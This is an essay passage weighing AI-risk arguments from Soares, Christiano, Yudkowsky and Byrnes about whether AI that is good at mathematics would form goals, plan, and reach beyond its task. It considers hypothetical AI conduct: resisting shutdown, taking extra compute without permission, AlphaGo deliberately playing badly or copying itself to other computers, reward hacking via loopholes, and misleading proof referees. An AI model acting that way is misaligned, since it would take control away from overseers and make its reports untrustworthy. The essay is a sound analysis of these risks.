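Soares made a related claim in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Responding to people who said language models had turned out not to want much, he argued that this was nearly the same fact as their inability to do long tasks, such as large engineering projects. He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say that it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

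His reason is that the world is large and surprising, so any long plan will go wrong, and only something that keeps coming back to its target after each surprise will reach it. He adds that the target needn't be the one its makers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, for example, but humans invented birth control. Such a system would be good at getting around obstacles in general, including attempts to switch it off.

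Part of this applies to mathematics. Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a long plan in advance, because it would have to cover every possible result of every step. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game, and has to think again at each new position. A researcher likewise can't decide beforehand what to do about every calculation that might fail, so she has to digest each result as it comes. A model that works on a conjecture for three days, dropping approaches and finding others, wants the proof, in Soares's sense of the word.

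But the obstacles the system has learned to get around are things like a counterexample or a missing lemma. His conclusion about shutdown requires it to treat the off switch as the same kind of obstacle. To do that, it has to represent the switch, recognize that being off would stop the proof, and have some way to avoid being turned off.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. If you ask a good enough system which action would get the most of X, it will give good answers that adapt to obstacles. But you can then ask it about Y, and it will help you get Y instead, so in this sense you control what it wants. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on the other sense, in which you can't control the system's goals or trust its behaviour in tests. Christiano thought Soares's claim was convincing mostly because it switched between the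 two.

This resembles giving Ruth, Sam and Tilda the cubes instead of the odd numbers, because both change the task to learn what a goal depends on. Epoch's test does this on a small scale, since the models could either prove or disprove each conjecture. Astra proved some and disproved others, so it apparently wasn't aiming for a particular answer, though a model aiming for high scores would have behaved the same way.

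Soares's defenders answered that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something. They treated whether people can see and control those wants as a separate question, and were less optimistic about it. Christiano didn't dismiss the danger either. He expected a system rewarded across many kinds of task to be particularly likely to want the reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it.

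Another commenter described how an AI could carry out a six-month project while a person, rather than the AI, held the long-term goal. The person would review an hour of the AI's work at a time and rate how good each action looked for the project as a whole. The AI would then learn to take actions that a reviewer thinks promising, though it might perform much worse this way. In mathematics, a supervisor could do the same by judging a student's lemmas, and Ayres did something similar when he told his schoolgirls which side to calculate first.

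Christiano also asked which task an AI couldn't do until it wanted things. A commenter replied with an earlier suggestion of Soares's, which was to train a model only on text written before 1990 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should aim at. The model would pass if it worked out for itself that people can't state the right goal directly, and proposed an indirect way of finding it. This tests whether a model can have a deep new idea, but it isn't obvious that having one requires wanting anything, since Poincaré had one on an omnibus in the middle of a conversation.

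### The argument in 2025 and 2026

According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, the third chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI lacks desires of its own, but that we can reason about it as though it had them. The blogger has no doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but disputes crediting an AI with preferences in the first place. Christiano makes a similar complaint.

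Soares summarized the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking that year, saying that if AI systems don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. When the host asked why helpful chatbots shouldn't reassure us, he returned to the comparison with evolution. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several published replies to the book, including one by Joe Carlsmith and one called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

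In his 2026 essay, Amodei takes the other side of this question, denying that powerful models must pursue a single goal cleanly, though he still thinks they are dangerous. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between the two sides in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He agrees with Yudkowsky that future AI will probably pursue goals ruthlessly, and with Yudkowsky's critics that the language models of the time mostly didn't. He attributes the difference to where the systems' abilities come from, which is relevant to whether we can learn anything about AI from mathematicians.

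### From mathematicians to machines

The inference from human research to dangerous AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Mathematicians get hard results by predicting the outcomes of their options and comparing them.
2. An AI that gets equally hard results will work in the same way.
3. An AI that plans toward goals within mathematics will come to have goals about the world.
4. So an AI that is good enough at mathematics will have reasons to gather power and resist shutdown.

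A reassuring argument with the same second premise is that mathematicians don't really plan, AI will work as they do, and capable AI therefore needn't plan either.

Whether mathematicians plan over outcomes depends on the decision. When they choose a problem, they forecast whether they can solve it and who will care. When they choose an approach, some imagine how it would play out before they start, as Carlson and Bloom observed, but they usually consider one approach at a time. Many of the steps inside a proof come from habit. So mathematicians plan over outcomes in some decisions, but nobody has shown that those decisions make the results possible.

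The answer also depends on what counts as planning. Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" for something much broader than choosing an action by comparing predicted outcomes. In the chats with Ngo, he gave the example of a cat that fails to catch a mouse. Small parts of its brain adjust, and it responds differently the next time without imagining anything. He says that the search is spread through the cat's history, and that humans also contain fragments of consequentialism that get things done because of how they fit together. A mathematician's trained taste would be such a fragment. Yudkowsky's view could therefore survive even if every mathematician worked by feel, because he would ask how that feel became so good.

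That makes his claim harder to test. If a sense of beauty, a habit and a forecast all count as consequentialist, then nearly anything that reliably succeeds does too, and the claim that capable AI must be consequentialist becomes almost true by definition. We would then need a separate argument that this broad kind of consequentialism is dangerous, since the cat, for example, isn't likely to resist being reprogrammed.

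The claim that AI will work the way people do is weaker than it looks, whichever conclusion it is meant to support. People find good chess moves by considering a few possibilities, while AlphaZero examines thousands. If Gowers is right, language models find some proofs by trying ideas that people would reject as unlikely to work.

Byrnes suggests that today's models are nonetheless humanlike in that they learned by predicting human text. He uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much of their ability comes from this. A model's chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem might be 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training and 1 in 1,000 after it has learned to predict text. It might rise to 1 in 100 after training on ratings of its answers, and to 30% after practice on problems with checkable answers. The chance doubles about 156 times during text prediction and about 8 times after that, so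 about 95% of the doublings come from copying people.

The result of this calculation depends largely on the starting point, since almost any English sentence is astronomically unlikely to come from an untrained network. Measured from the end of text-prediction training, later training multiplies the chance by 300, which is enough to turn a curiosity into a useful prover. For an open problem, the model had no human proof to copy, so it could have copied only the methods and the appearance of someone using them.

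Byrnes expects models to become less trustworthy as more of their skill comes from practising for rewards. A model that copies people's behaviour also picks up much of their ordinary decency, but one that practises for rewards learns whatever succeeds, including cheating where its makers have left a loophole. He also expects a later kind of AI that learns only from rewards, as he thinks people do. The comparison with mathematicians would suit such an AI better, and he thinks this AI would be far more dangerous, partly because it would lack people's social instincts.

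We might instead argue, without comparing AI to mathematicians, that hard problems require planning no matter who solves them. Examples of mathematicians who plan can't prove this, because a machine might still find another way, but a single mathematician who proved deep theorems without any planning would refute it. A convincing counterexample is hard to find, since even Huh got his tool from Hironaka, who had a definite goal. Perhaps some mathematicians can succeed without planning because others in the profession plan.

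### How a goal in mathematics could reach outside it

The danger depends on the third premise, and research mathematics offers an example. Wiles's goal of proving a theorem was within mathematics, but he kept his work secret to protect it, which was a choice about what other people knew and did. He made that choice because he lived in the world, understood how colleagues behave, and could see that interruptions would lower his chances.

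An AI would need the same things. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of proving a theorem with its current computing budget and would have a 40% chance with twice as much. If it can only choose steps in Lean, the 40% figure never affects what it does. If it can ask for a bigger budget, it has a reason to ask. If it can also take more without permission, it has a reason to do that, unless it cares about something else or expects to be caught. The theorem is the same in all three cases, which differ only in the system's options and its knowledge of its own situation.

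How much use a system has for power also depends on its exact goal. In a later conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky called the Go program AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist" and described what would make it frightening. It might play badly on purpose so that people would play it more often and it would win more games in total, or it might copy itself onto badly defended computers to go on playing. Both strategies make sense only if the goal is to win as many games as possible, rather than to win the current one. Similarly, a system whose goal is to prove one theorem before its 72 hours run out has much less use for power than one whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible forever. AI Impacts argues more generally in a post that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to gather resources, and that it isn't obvious that a powerful AI would have such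 goals.

Yudkowsky's best argument against relying on narrow goals concerns planners that only solve imaginary problems. Ngo had suggested that such a planner would differ from one that pursues goals in its real situation. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but argued that if somebody described the real world to it as another problem, it would produce dangerous plans without any internal change. AlphaProof is protected from this because nobody can express a hospital or a bank as a position in Lean. A general language model isn't protected, even if people use it only for mathematics, because it can reason about anything they can describe in words.

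Ngo asked whether training could at least get a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would use its answer. Yudkowsky replied that for a system designing microscopic machines, 1% would be lethal. A system writing a proof has less scope for manipulation, because a computer can check the proof and people don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

When people check the proofs, a mathematical goal can easily become a goal about people. A system trained on Lean's checks is rewarded only for valid proofs, apart from bugs, but one trained on human ratings is rewarded for proofs that people find convincing, and one way to convince people is to write confidently about a step that doesn't work. First Proof's referees found answers that hurried over the hardest steps. The systems may simply not have been good enough at mathematics, and nobody has shown that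 any of them meant to mislead. But if a system did aim for a referee's approval, its goal would be a state of the world, because it would be trying to affect what the referee believes.

Finally, a model's goals about the world need not come from mathematics. The companies train their general models on many tasks, some of which require acting on the world, and a model might acquire such goals from those tasks and still have them when it does mathematics. Its proofs would then be evidence of how capable it is but would reveal little about its goals.

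### How the five views change the conclusion

If Pólya and Gowers are right, research needs a goal but little foresight. An AI that worked this way would resemble Ganesalingam and Gowers's program, which never considers anything outside the problem. The argument that hard mathematics requires dangerous planning would then fail for any theorem that somebody else has chosen. It could still hold when the AI chooses its own problems, because the AI would have to forecast which results are within reach and which would interest people.

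In Poincaré's view, the decisive ideas come from blind combination and a filter that responds to beauty. An AI that worked this way would have no plan for an inspector to find when such an idea arose. But if its filter came from rewards for past successes, it would be hard to tell what the filter favoured.

A finding that mathematicians wander wouldn't by itself make AI safe. Atiyah and Huh's view sounds the most reassuring, since an AI without a target has no target to defend, but developers can build systems that plan even if people don't, as they did with AlphaProof. Training that rewards success may also produce planning if planning works. And a mathematician who wanders may still plan at a larger scale, as Atiyah seems to have done. A system that plans how to satisfy its curiosity can use extra computers as readily as one trying to prove a theorem.

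An AI that follows whatever is interesting may also leave mathematics, as readily as Lehman and Stanley's robots left the maze once two of its outer walls were removed. Because the AI wouldn't have stated an aim, nobody could check its behaviour against one.

Thurston's view shifts the conclusion the other way. If the product of mathematics is human understanding, then a mathematician's goal is already about the world. Thurston held back theorems because of what he expected other people to do. An AI good at producing understanding would have to model people and choose its actions for their effect on what people think. Yudkowsky excluded this when he imagined an AI that didn't have to explain its theorems to anyone. So the mathematical AI that Thurston would value most, even if entirely benevolent, is less isolated from the world than one that only produces proofs.

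The view that fits Wiles and Tao, that mathematicians explore in pursuit of fixed goals, gives the most support to the claim that hard research takes planning. Even apparent detours can come from comparing outcomes, if the comparison includes the value of what the mathematician might learn. This view also suggests that the longest projects require persistence of the kind Soares describes. But if mathematicians do plan, that wouldn't by itself be alarming. AlphaProof compares options more thoroughly than any mathematician does, and the outcomes it compares are all positions in a proof. Planning gives a system reasons to gain power only if its goals include outcomes beyond its task that it can affect.

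A later review of Soares's post argues that even an AI that wants to reach a distant goal could also want to act with integrity, as people can, and that the second want could outweigh the first. Wiles hid his work from his colleagues but didn't sabotage theirs, though someone who wanted only to be first with the proof might have considered it. The review argues only that such an AI is possible in principle and doesn't say how to build one.
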